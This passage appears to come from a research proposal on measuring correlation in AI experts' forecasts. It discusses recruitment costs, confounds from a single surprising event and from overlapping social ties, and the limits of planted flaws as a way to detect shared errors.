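Recruitment is the part of the study most likely to fail in practice. The study would take perhaps six hours of each person's time. Even at AI Impacts' response rate of about 10%, the investigators would have to invite 4,000 people to recruit 400. Paying participants $100 an hour would cost $240,000 and might still not attract the most prominent experts, whose opinions others repeat most often. Participants who know the study's purpose may also exaggerate their independence, for example by leaving well-known works out of the reading inventory.

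One surprising event could distort a year of forecasts. If a new system performs far better than almost anyone expected, nearly everyone's AI forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and the correlation will look high in both camps. Repeating the study in another year would show how much of the correlation persists. Many ties also occur together, as when the same person takes BlueDot's course and receives its grant. The study may therefore show that people in one circle make similar mistakes, but not whether money, training or friendship is responsible.

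The forecasts could also be falsely reassuring, because experts may make unrelated errors about the coming year and still share a mistake about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The planted flaws would help investigators detect some mistakes of this kind, but only in arguments they already know are flawed.
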